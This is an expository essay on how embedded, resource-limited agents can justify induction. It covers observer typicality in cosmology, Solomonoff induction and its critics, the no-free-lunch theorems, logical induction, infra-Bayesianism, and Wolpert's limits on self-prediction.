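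Self-sampling has its own difficulty, because its result depends on the choice of reference class even when the physics is the same. Suppose that nine in ten of the inhabited patches in the patchy world support only bacteria, while every inhabited place in the lawful world supports beings like us. If the reference class consists of beings like us, the probability of universal laws stays at 0.25. If it includes every information-gathering subsystem, bacteria included, we are certain to find ourselves somewhere as orderly as this in the lawful world but have only a one in ten chance of doing so in the patchy world. The probability of universal laws then rises to 0.77.

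### Are we typical?

Self-sampling assumes that we are typical. Formally, each of the *N* observers in the class has a probability of 1/*N* of being us (*Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, 2017). Hartle and Srednicki objected in *Are We Typical?* (2007) that we have no evidence for this assumption. They imagine two theories, one on which intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and one on which they don't. Jupiter is so large that these "Jovians" would greatly outnumber humans. Someone who insists that humans are typical would reject the first theory without looking at Jupiter, because if it were true, a random intelligent being would almost certainly be a Jovian.

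Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for reasoning as if some process had picked us at random. Some beings on Earth noticed that they existed and called themselves human, and whatever happens on Jupiter did not affect that. We are also plainly untypical of some classes we belong to, such as compact objects with a mass between 10 and 100 kilograms. Hartle and Srednicki concluded that a theory should be judged only by the probability it gives that our data occur at least once, whatever other observers may see.

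The main example is close to the question of global regularity. A universe passes through many cycles. On one theory all the cycles are red, while on the other only some are red and the rest are blue. We exist and see red. If both theories include many red cycles, both make it almost certain that somebody sees red, so our observation cannot help us choose between them.

This rule undoes the work of the telescope. Give the patchy world 1,000 inhabited patches, each with a 1% chance of seeing order outside by a fluke. The chance that at least one of them sees it is

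$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

The astronomers' discovery is now almost as likely in the patchy world as in the lawful one, so the probability of universal laws stays at 0.25. Getting 0.97 required the further assumption that our view is no more likely to be a fluke than anyone else's.

Page (2007) centred his reply, *Typicality Defended*, on this point. In a universe where one region has an observer who sees $D_1$ and 999 regions each have an observer who sees $D_2$, both observations certainly occur, so their probabilities of occurring add up to 2. But no single observer sees both. Page argues that a theory's probabilities for what "we" observe should add up to 1, and that the natural values are 0.001 for $D_1$ and 0.999 for $D_2$. He accepts that nobody selected us at random, but thinks we may calculate as if somebody had. Otherwise, he warns, every theory with a large and varied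 enough universe would predict our data equally well, and much of cosmology would stop being an observational science.

*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) extends the complaint to ordinary experiments. If a theory gets credit whenever some laboratory somewhere obtains our result, then building a second laboratory makes the results of both less conclusive, because a fluke has another chance to occur. This objection is convincing because scientists repeat experiments expecting to learn more by repeating them.

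Srednicki and Hartle later included typicality in their scheme, but as an assumption that scientists may revise. In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), they add to each physical theory *T* a "xerographic distribution" ξ, named after the photocopier, which assigns each observer who might be us a probability of being us. They then test the pair (*T*, ξ) against the evidence. *The Xerographic Distribution* (2010) explains why no theory of physics can supply ξ by itself. Even a complete, deterministic theory predicts only what happens to each copy of us and does not specify which copy is "us".

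In the red and blue universe, a ξ that is uniform over all observers makes seeing red more likely if every cycle is red. In the three worlds, it restores the factor of 100 in favour of universal laws and the probability of 0.97. If ξ is uniform only over the observers who see what we see, the evidence again does not favour any of the theories. Srednicki and Hartle note that this second choice explains our data better, "trivially", because it rules out our seeing anything else. Fit to past data is therefore a poor way to choose ξ. They put more weight on whether a theory and its ξ together make firm predictions that later observations confirm, and they use this criterion to justify assuming that we are not among the observers with false memories.

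The two sides now differ more in some cases than in others. Srednicki and Hartle agree that every laboratory experiment relies implicitly on some assumption of typicality, and that nothing about our laboratory gives us reason to assume otherwise. They object to keeping typicality fixed while discarding every theory that conflicts with it. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) supports them, finding that typicality does not always make our observations most likely when both the theory and the typicality assumption ξ may vary. But *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that different combinations of assumptions can lead to the same predictions, in which case we could not tell them apart by observation.

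An agent needs to make only a modest assumption of typicality to learn from its telescope. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) defends such an assumption. Scientists must start by treating repeated measurements as representative of what they measure, and can then look for signs of bias. An astronomer who trusts the light of distant galaxies makes the same assumption without having to decide whether humans are typical of all conscious beings.

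### Charging for location

A proposal known as UDASSA tries to settle both the prior over worlds and the prior over observers with a single rule. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption", and the idea began on a mailing list that Wei Dai, who has since rejected it, ran in the late 1990s. It applies the universal distribution to observers as well as worlds. An observer's weight depends on the number of bits needed to state the laws of its world plus the number needed to locate it there:

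$$w(\text{observer}) \propto 2^{-(\text{bits for the laws} \;+\; \text{bits for the location})}$$

Hutter developed a formal rule of this kind, though he uses it to choose between theories. He guesses that the known laws of physics would fit into a program of about 20,000 characters, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. To pick out one person, he numbers all the stars that have ever existed in the order they formed. Specifying the Sun then takes about 75 bits, the Earth 3 more, and one of seven billion humans another 33, for a total of 111 bits.

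Counting the bits needed to specify an observer's location keeps a theory from being favored merely because it includes everything. A tiny program can write out the counting numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and the resulting string contains every finite pattern, including a perfect record of our universe. But specifying where that record begins takes about as many bits as writing out the record itself. Hutter calls such a theory "a theory of nothing" unless it includes the location.

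The bits needed to locate the observer also affect the choice between global and local laws. Suppose a theory with local laws needs 50 extra bits to say that its laws hold only in the Solar System. It can then leave out the 75 bits for finding the Sun, because there is only one orderly place to look.

| | Laws | Limit on the laws | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful everywhere | 16,000 | 0 | 111 | 16,111 |
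| Lawful only in the Solar System | 16,000 | 50 | 36 | 16,086 |

The patchy theory is 25 bits shorter than the lawful one, so its observer starts with 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the weight. Telescope observations can quickly reverse this advantage, because the patchy theory needs one more bit for every bit of starlight that the universal laws predict and it leaves to chance. After 25 such bits the two theories are equally probable, and after 35, far fewer than astronomers have collected, the lawful theory is about a thousand times as probable.

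The rule gives less weight to observers who are harder to locate, so the total weight stays finite even in infinite worlds, where self-indication breaks down. Another advantage is that it needs no reference class, but it has some strange consequences.

Suppose identical people occupy identical rooms numbered from one to a million, and the shortest way to locate a person is to write the room number in binary. The number 1 takes one digit and 1,000,000 takes twenty. Each extra digit halves a person's weight, so the person in the first room gets 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, times the weight of the person in the last, although only their room numbers differ. With only two rooms, each occupant should think room 1 twice as likely as room 2. Each should then accept a bet that pays $4 in room 1 and costs $6 in room 2, since its expected value seems to be about 67 cents. But if both accept, they lose $2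 in total.

Door numbers are unlikely to be the shortest way to find anybody, but nobody knows what the shortest way is, and it may depend on which computer is used as the standard. The 50 bits in the table were also a guess. A fuller account would have to add to the patchy theory's total the bits needed to describe the starting arrangement of the Sun and planets, which the lawful theory derives from the Big Bang. The shortest program might not divide neatly into laws and a location, since the same bits could encode both. It is also unclear why the rule should lead anyone to expect to be an observer, when a single elementary particle is presumably much easier to specify than a person.

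So UDASSA shows how the number of bits needed to specify a location would enter the calculation, but it can't yet produce the probabilities it is meant to provide. This hardly matters when comparing global with local laws, because the outside evidence is strong enough to outweigh any plausible error in the number of bits. It matters much more for "lawful until tomorrow", where there is no such evidence and the answer depends only on the number of bits.

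### Worlds first or experience first

The claim that simple worlds are more probable can refer to two different priors. The first is a prior over worlds, which weights each world by the length of its laws and then discards those without observers. *Why Occam's Razor* uses this approach and concludes that we should find ourselves in one of the simplest universes able to support self-aware beings. The second is a prior over one's own experience, which gives weight to short programs that would produce that experience, whether or not they describe a world that contains anyone else.

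The prior over worlds favors a short program that runs every other program, a little at a time. This program generates every computable universe, with all their observers, and takes fewer bits to specify than the laws of physics. Conditioning on the existence of observers cannot rule it out, because it contains observers like us. But it doesn't help us predict what we will see next, because the laws continue to hold for some of those observers and fail tomorrow for others. The red and blue cycles pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

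To get predictions out of this program, Hutter adds the assumption that we are equally likely to be in the output of any program up to some great length *L*. If the first *l* bits determine what a program does, there are about 2^(*L*−*l*) ways to fill in the rest. Each extra bit in *l* halves this number, which reproduces the weights of the universal distribution. Einstein expected chaos because he treated all outcomes as equally likely, but if we treat all programs as equally likely, we should expect order. We can't infer which assumption to make from the existence of observers.

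If we start with a prior over experience, we don't have to work out which observer we are. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) describes an extreme version, which denies that agents are fundamentally located in an external world. In this theory, an agent at a given moment is a pattern of information *x*, its "self state", and the theory specifies only how likely each next state *y* is. It uses the probabilities that a universal method of induction would assign, so an orderly past makes an orderly future likely.

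McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate this view with each other, Müller as its defender and McQueen as its critic. In the simplest version of the theory, a world still appears, though as a result and not as a premise. Take any computable world *W* that would give an agent's states the probabilities $\mu_W$, and let $K(\mu_W)$ be the length of the shortest program for those probabilities. Then with a probability of at least

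$$2^{-K(\mu_W)}$$

the agent's chances will come to match those of something living in *W*. Simpler worlds have higher guaranteed minimums. Under further conditions, what happens to a friend from the friend's own point of view also comes to match what the agent sees happen to the friend, so the two can treat the world as shared.

McQueen objects that the theory's central quantity, the probability that "you" will move from state *x* to state *y*, is not well defined. Something has to make that move. Either selves exist in addition to the states, which the theory doesn't mention, or they are made out of the states, and then it is unclear what the probabilities are probabilities of.

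The guarantee is also weak. For a world whose probabilities take 16,000 bits to state, the minimum probability is 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem shows that such a world can appear, not that it should be expected. The theory does make it likely that an orderly experience will continue in an orderly way, because its rule for moving between states favours compressible futures by definition. An agent that starts from its own experience can therefore expect lasting regularity without counting observers or patches, but only by assuming from the start that orderly futures are more likely, which the prior over worlds left open.

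## What must an agent with limited computing power assume about the world?

An agent that wants to learn has to treat some futures as more likely than others. The no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, shows that if we count all possible worlds equally, every method of prediction is right only as often as guessing.

Suppose an agent has observed three bits and must predict the fourth. The 16 possible four-bit worlds form eight pairs whose members differ only in the last bit, such as 0100 and 0101. Any fixed method makes the same prediction in both worlds of a pair, because the first three bits are the same, so it is right in exactly one of them. Every such method is therefore right in eight of the 16 worlds, and after 000, predicting 0 is no better than predicting 1.

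Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the mornings before. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of guessing. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three and three errors in one. This is because a method and a pattern of hits and misses together determine the history. For example, if the pattern is hit, miss, hit, then the first morning matched the method's first guess, the second was the opposite of its second guess, and the third matched its third. Since there are eight patterns and eight histories, each method produces each pattern exactly once.

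Giving every possible world equal prior probability led Einstein to expect chaos. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this prior amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, so it is unsurprising that all learning methods perform equally well under it. In 1996, Wolpert had defended equal weights as the average case, arguing that method A beats method B under as many priors as B beats A. But this argument depends on counting the priors equally, which needs justification just as much as counting the worlds equally does.

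A weaker result holds despite the objection. Any method that relies only on data does badly in some world where another method does well. A learner must therefore favour some regularities over others, even if nobody has stated the preference. Wolpert applies this to scientists in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), arguing that their habit of testing a model on data they held back must correspond to a bias towards some particular prior.

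### The most permissive prior

The universal distribution also favours some regularities, but it excludes very few, because it gives some weight to every pattern that a program can produce. To measure how well it predicts, charge a predictor −log₂ *p* bits whenever it gave probability *p* to the bit that arrives. A fifty-fifty prediction costs one bit, and a confident correct one costs almost nothing. The total cost on a sequence *x* is then −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to *x* as a whole. For the universal distribution *M*, this probability is a weighted sum over hypotheses. A hypothesis μ whose program is ℓ bits long contributes its own probability for *x*, times 2^(−ℓ), so

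$$M(x) \ge 2^{-\ell}\mu(x) \quad\text{and hence}\quad \text{cost}(M) \le \text{cost}(\mu) + \ell$$

If μ predicts the whole sequence with certainty, its loss is zero, and *M* loses at most ℓ bits in total. *M* loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so it can do this at most ℓ times. If "print 01 forever" takes 20 bits, *M* makes at most 20 such mistakes on the alternating string, however long it runs. The bound doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen, so a predictor could be right a billion times and then wrong about a bit that matters.

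Hutter wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that Solomonoff's prior solves the old problem of choosing prior probabilities, and in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* he called it superior to all other priors. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that it achieves so much.

The usual guarantee assumes that a program generates the sequence, perhaps with the help of coin tosses, and nobody knows whether nature works like that. We can avoid this assumption by comparing *M* with other predictors. The inequality holds for every sequence, including those that no program generates, so *M* always does almost as well as any computable predictor.

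However, *M* is not computable, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing each new bit to be one that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on this sequence, but a program only slightly longer than the predictor's own can generate it. So every predictor that an agent can run fails on some world about as complex as the predictor.

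Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to avoid this problem by including programs that may stop producing output. A computer can then approximate the probability that *M* gives to any sequence, with estimates that rise towards the right value and never fall. But a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of the ratio can get worse before they converge, with no general way to tell when they have come close. An agent that has to act must stop the calculation before then or risk waiting forever. If it uses a computable rule for stopping, it is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies again.

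The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs. Someone could design a computer with a very short instruction for "print 01 ten times, then 1 forever". After twenty alternating digits, a reasoner who used that computer would confidently expect a 1. Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the predictions from different computers converge given enough data. They also argue that agents can use computable approximations of *M*, which is itself not computable. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these replies conflict, because different computable approximations do not always converge.

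A world can be simple and computable but still impossible to learn for anything that lives in it, because an agent inside it has limited computing power. Suppose a world encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a good cipher and a 128-bit key, and displays the result. A fairly short program generates this sequence, so *M* would make at most some thousands of mistakes. But an agent that tries a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try them all, and if the cipher is good, no other method is much faster. Until the agent finds the key, the sequence looks like coin tosses.

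### Does the universal distribution justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that the universal distribution does not justify this advice. A predictor that uses the distribution favours short programs and provably learns every computable pattern, but the proof only requires every computable hypothesis to have some weight. It holds no matter which hypotheses have more.

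In the earlier example, "print 01 forever" took 20 bits and "print 01 ten times, then 1 forever" took 35. Suppose we swap their weights, so that the second program is 32,768 times as probable as the first. After twenty alternating digits, the predictor predicts a 1, but the next digit is 0. This rules out the second program, and the predictor is right from then on, so the swap causes only one extra mistake.

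In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg reports a theorem that we get exactly the same family of predictors whether we weight programs by their length on some universal computer or give the hypotheses any computable set of nonzero weights. The same predictor may therefore show a preference for simplicity under one description but not under another. Sterkenburg concludes that the assumption behind Solomonoff's method is computability, and that simplicity adds nothing to the proof.

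This is convincing about the long run. But an agent that can tolerate only a few mistakes must also care about the short run, where the weights matter. If the true hypothesis has weight *w*, the predictor may lose up to −log₂ *w* bits before learning it, so a preference for short programs prevents mistakes in a simple world and adds them in a complicated one. Every prior over programs must follow Occam's razor in a weak sense. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 1,000 programs can have a weight of a thousandth or more, and all programs beyond some length must have less. But this gives no reason to prefer steady alternation to a switch after twenty digits, so anyone who prefers it is making an assumption about the world. Louis and his co-authors discuss Sterkenburg's criticism in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) and consider the question still open.

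### Too small for a single hypothesis

A predictor that uses *M* needs unlimited memory. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant point out that the character Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis about her world, because she is smaller than it.

Lewandowski and colleagues proved a related limit for what they call universal-local environments. A world is universal if its dynamics can carry out any computation, so it can contain agents. It is local if the next state of each small piece depends only on that piece and its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. The Game of Life is both. An agent in it occupies a finite number of cells, so it has a finite number of possible states. For example, ten cells that are each black or white have 1,024 possible states. If the agent's input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot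 keep time with something that happens every 2,000 steps.

The proof excludes anything the agent might store outside itself. People extend their memories with notebooks, although these are finite too. Lewandowski and colleagues also mention that an agent is made of many cells, so it cannot observe or affect arbitrarily small parts of its world, and that each step of its thinking may take several steps of the world's time.

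Locality also lets us work out how much information a detailed prediction can require. A cell's colour one step from now depends on a square of 3 by 3 cells, and its colour after *k* steps depends on a square of 2*k* + 1 by 2*k* + 1 cells. To predict a single cell's colour 100 steps ahead with certainty, an agent may have to know the present colours of 40,401 cells. But a large world can still be easy to predict. An almost empty grid is also larger than any agent, and most of it is perfectly predictable.

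Bayesian reasoning normally assumes realizability, which means that the true world is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives some probability. An agent that cannot store a description of its world cannot satisfy this assumption in the usual way. *Embedded World-Models*, written by Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what can go wrong without realizability.

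Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one third of the time or that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 80, so the agent gives odds of 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) to one in favour of a false hypothesis. If the tossing continues, the agent will keep switching between the two false hypotheses forever.

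This agent has three of the problems on MIRI's list. Its beliefs never settle, events that it considers two-thirds likely happen only half the time, and its estimate of the average is wrong. In more complicated worlds, it may also misidentify hidden variables and causes. The bound on prediction loss still holds because it doesn't require a true hypothesis, so the agent predicts almost as well as the better of its two hypotheses, even when it is almost certain of something false.

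Adding a third hypothesis would solve the problem for the coin, but a small agent can't keep adding hypotheses until one of them describes its whole world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restores realizability even for agents that must predict themselves, but only by giving them an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer can.

### Knowing the rule but not the result

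A small agent might still have a complete description of its world if the description were short. The rule of the Game of Life takes only a few sentences. An agent could know the rule and the starting pattern but still not know whether a particular cell will be black after a million steps. The Game of Life can simulate any computer, so no general method can determine what every pattern will eventually do. MIRI calls this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes.

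Logical uncertainty is a problem for ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which requires every hypothesis to give a definite probability to each possible observation. If an agent can't work out what a hypothesis predicts, it doesn't know how much an observation should raise or lower the hypothesis's probability. A faster computer would not remove the difficulty entirely, because Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent that starts with a computable assignment and updates it whenever it proves a theorem therefore has no correct hypothesis, like the agent with the coin, and its beliefs can swing wildly.

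Bayesians often defend their rules by pointing out that anyone who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets certain to lose money. An agent that does not know all the consequences of its beliefs cannot rule out every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore set a lower standard, called logical induction, which covers only bets somebody could find quickly.

"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the agent sets new prices each day as more theorems are proved elsewhere. A trader is any reasonably fast program (one that runs in polynomial time) that uses past prices to decide what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent satisfies the paper's criterion if no trader exploits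 the market.

Suppose the agent keeps pricing shares in statements like "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. About one in ten of the digits checked so far is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares receives 30 cents for each and pays out 10 cents on average. If the agent never changed its prices, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The price must therefore move towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits better. The agent ends up with a sensible probability for a digit it has not had time to calculate.

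Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use. The criterion also concerns only the long run. It doesn't limit how long the agent may set foolish prices, and an agent with a short life might need answers before its prices become sensible.

A commenter on the forum version of *Embedded World-Models* objected more broadly that theories of ideal reasoning usually recommend a method that draws on the best of all the strategies an agent could practically follow, but the method itself is usually impractical. Solomonoff's method competes with computable predictors but is not computable, and the algorithm for logical induction can run more slowly than the traders it must resist.

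Another commenter answered that impractical ideals can still be useful. A perfect chess player would search every possible continuation, which is impossible, but searching a few moves ahead and estimating the strength of the resulting positions works well. The first commenter replied that many different procedures approach the same ideal as their resources grow, so the ideal can't explain why one works better than another when both stop early. Sterkenburg similarly points out that, with a suitable choice of computer, any computable predictor counts as an approximation to *M*. These ideals set a standard for unlimited or very patient reasoners, but an agent with limited computing power also needs some reason to think that its shortcut suits its world.

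### When a small summary is enough

Coarse-graining is the most important shortcut. It works when a small summary of what the agent has seen contains everything relevant to what it wants to predict. John Wentworth, who studies abstraction as a route to understanding embedded agents, and David Lorell have made this precise with the idea of a "natural latent". Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, such as what the agent has already seen and what it will see later. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

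- Once we know Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂.
- *X*₁ alone determines Λ, and so does *X*₂ alone.

For example, a factory might make two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. An agent watches 1,000 tosses of one coin and wants to predict the next 1,000. The kind of coin is a natural latent for all practical purposes. Once the agent knows the kind, past tosses don't help it predict future ones, and 1,000 tosses reveal the kind with near certainty. The agent can forget the 1,000 bits it has seen, remember only the kind, which takes one bit, and predict just as well.

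A short proof shows that natural latents do not depend much on which agent is observing. Suppose a second agent uses a different variable Γ, which also captures everything that *X*₁ reveals about *X*₂. Given Γ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. But each of them determines Λ, so if Λ could still vary once Γ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ would vary together and would not be independent. Γ must therefore determine Λ. This means that two agents with different senses and concepts will both have the natural latent in their models, as long as each model keeps everything that links *X*₁ and *X*₂.

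The proof does not show that a natural latent exists, or that it is small. If *X*₁ is 1,000 fair coin tosses and *X*₂ is an exact copy, the natural latent is all 1,000 bits. Even a small natural latent may take too long to find. In the encrypted world, the key is a natural latent because it determines both the past and the future, and a long enough stretch of either determines the key. Any agent could remember the key's 128 bits, but it couldn't find them in time.

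Even a good summary may not cover every situation. MIRI notes that a small agent needs models at several levels of detail, which may contradict one another, and that standard probability theory gives little guidance on when to switch between them.

### Learning that never finishes

A summary can also go out of date if something it leaves out changes. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the best use of a limited capacity may be to keep learning instead of settling on a fixed model. They measure this with a quantity called interactivity:

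$$I = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

Here *K* is description length, and the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour given the past behaviour as input. Interactivity is high if an agent's future behaviour is complex in itself but easy to describe given its past. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity.

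Nobody can compute description length, so the experiment used prediction errors instead. The agent had no outside world and observed only its own actions. At each step, a neural network chose the next action, a list of 1,000 numbers, while a simple linear predictor learned to predict the actions. The researchers trained the network to choose actions that the predictor would get wrong if it stopped learning but could get right if it continued.

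An experiment compared two kinds of network. A deep linear network has several layers but can only compute weighted sums. A ReLU network also replaces negative numbers with zero between layers, so it can represent many more patterns. The linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing a changing wave, and adding layers improved their scores considerably. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

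Being able to represent more patterns therefore did not help the agent keep learning. But the networks had at most four layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that unstable training partly explains the failure. The measure also gives a score of zero, by definition, to any predictor that stops learning. An animal born with the right preference in an unchanging world would score badly, even though it would gain nothing by learning.

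### A weaker premise

An agent needs to assume only that it can learn some useful part of the world with the computing power and time it has. This means that there is a summary of that part which the agent can store, find from the observations it has time to make, and turn into predictions before it has to act. The agent does not have to assume that the whole world is simple, or even that a program could generate it. The assumption could hold in a world with incomputable events, and it fails in the encrypted world even though that world is computable.

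The premise is that the world has local regularities the agent can find and use with its limited computing power. *E. coli* can detect that a concentration is rising, but a perfect theory of chemistry would be useless to it because it couldn't store one. Hartle's argument supports the premise for the past, because a lineage that has survived by using information must have found regularities simple enough for it to use.

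The useful part can also differ from one problem to the next. Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard learning methods take a model as input along with the data. The user can choose a model that suits the problem, and mathematicians can prove that the method does well if the model is right, so nobody has to make the general assumption that the world is easy to learn.

An agent that understands only part of its world needs a way to stop the rest from misleading it. Vanessa Kosoy developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism for this purpose. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she illustrated the difficulty to Daniel Filan with a stream of bits in which only the even-numbered ones follow a pattern the agent can recognise.

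Suppose that 90% of the even-numbered bits are 1s and all the odd-numbered bits are 0s, and that a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses. Hypothesis B treats the even bits as fair coin tosses but gives each odd bit a 90% chance of being 0. On average, B's log loss is about 0.3 bits lower for each pair of bits. After 100 pairs, the agent will usually favour B by more than a million to one, and will treat the even bits as coin tosses even though it started with a hypothesis that was right about them.

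An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It can specify that 90% of the even bits are 1s and leave the odd bits open. The agent chooses the action whose expected result is best in the worst case the set allows. If it wins $1 for each even bit it predicts correctly, it can predict 1 every time and expect at least 90 cents per even bit, whatever the odd bits are.

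This guarantee requires the true world to be in the set, which is much easier to satisfy than realizability. It also depends on the even bits continuing to follow their pattern. Because the agent prepares for the worst about the odd bits, it may miss easy winnings there unless it also has a hypothesis that covers those bits.

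## What can an agent not learn because it is part of what it studies?

An agent with more memory or a faster computer could store longer patterns and try more keys, but it would still be part of the world it studies. Its instruments disturb whatever they measure, and its predictions are events that can affect what it predicts. An epistemic horizon is a limit on what an observer can learn that arises because the observer is a physical system in the world.

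### A question that no answer fits

David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, derived such a limit in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and simplified it in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). He starts with a set *U* of complete histories of the universe, each consistent with the laws of physics. An "inference device" is a pair of functions on these histories. For each history, the setup function *X* gives the device's question and configuration, and the conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no.

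Let Γ be whatever the device is supposed to find out, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup *x* that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". In every history *u*,

$$\text{if } X(u)=x, \text{ then } Y(u)=+1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u)=\gamma$$

Wolpert's smallest example has only three possible histories. With the weather filled in, it looks like this:

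| History | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Will it be cloudy? | yes | cloudy |
| *b* | Will it be clear? | no | cloudy |
| *c* | Will it be cloudy? | no | clear |

Every answer is correct, so by Wolpert's definition the device infers the weather, even though it never faces the question "Will it be clear?" on a clear day and may be right only by accident. This weak definition makes his negative results stronger, because a device that fails to meet it would also fail to meet a stricter one.

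Now let Γ be the device's own answer. Imagine a lamp that lights at noon if the device answers yes at eleven o'clock and stays dark if it answers no. If someone asks "Will the lamp be lit?", either answer is right. If someone asks "Will the lamp be dark?", either answer is wrong, because yes lights the lamp and no keeps it dark. To answer correctly, the device would need a setup that guarantees

$$Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

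and neither +1 nor −1 satisfies this equation. Every device therefore has at least one target that it cannot infer.

Knowing the outcome in advance doesn't help the device. Suppose someone truthfully tells it that the lamp will be dark. The lamp is dark only if the device answers no, so the device will still give the wrong answer. A second device could answer the question correctly, but if we combine the two into one system with one final answer, we can connect a new lamp to that answer in the same way.

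The proof doesn't use any particular law of physics. It would hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum events, and for a device more powerful than any computer. Since it doesn't depend on the order of events, it covers observation and memory as well as prediction. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense, because even in a deterministic universe, no intellect inside it could be sure of answering every question about the universe's future.

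The limit is narrow, however, because the impossible question is about an effect of the device's own answer, and most questions about the weather are not. Wolpert remarks that the limit is often irrelevant to the particular set of targets we usually care about. He also proved that some pair of functions infers any given single target, although this does not mean that anyone could build the device.

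The theorem also allows predictions that change what they predict. Wolpert points out that engineers know how to account for such effects in control systems. A traffic forecaster, for example, can account for how drivers will react to the forecast, provided some forecast would still be true after they heard it.

### When predictors predict each other

A related theorem concerns two devices. Suppose someone asks Bob "Will Alice answer yes?" and asks Alice "Will Bob answer no?". Bob is right only if their answers match, while Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong.

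Suppose Alice and Bob could each infer the other's answer. Bob would have a setup that guarantees $Y_B = Y_A$, and Alice would have one that guarantees $Y_A = -Y_B$. If any setup of Bob's can occur together with any setup of Alice's, some history contains both setups. In that history $Y_B = -Y_B$, which is impossible. Therefore, two devices whose questions can be set independently cannot both infer each other. In a group of such devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

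The independence condition is essential. If Bob's question restricts the questions Alice can face, the troublesome pair of questions might never occur, and Alice and Bob may each be able to infer the other.

This limit probably matters more in ordinary life than the lamp does, because rivals often try to predict each other. A goalkeeper wants to dive the way the penalty taker will shoot, and the penalty taker wants to shoot the other way. They can't both have a method that always works, but each can still learn something useful, such as how often the other goes left.

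### Observers made of particles

Wolpert's devices have no particular mechanism, so his theorems leave open what it takes to get information. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) studies this in a toy world of classical particles with deterministic laws. An observer in this world is made of particles too, and its record is the value of some of its own variables, such as the position of a pointer. Before a measurement, the observer knows the pointer's position (its "ready state") but not its momentum.

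Suppose that the object has position *q* and momentum *p*, and the pointer has position *Q* and momentum *P*. An interaction that measures the object's position changes these four numbers to

$$q' = q, \qquad p' = p - P, \qquad Q' = Q + q, \qquad P' = P$$

If the pointer starts at *Q* = 0 and ends at 4, the object's position is 4. But the interaction has also changed the object's momentum by *P*, an amount the observer does not know.

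The observer might try to measure *P* beforehand and correct for the disturbance. This requires a second pointer, whose own unknown momentum would shift the first pointer's starting position away from zero. Measuring the second pointer's momentum would require a third pointer, and so on without end.

An observer can use one pointer to record an object's momentum and then a second pointer to record its position. The observer then knows the object's complete state at the moment between the two measurements. But the momentum measurement had already disturbed the position, and the position measurement has since disturbed the momentum, so the observer does not fully know either the original state or the present one.

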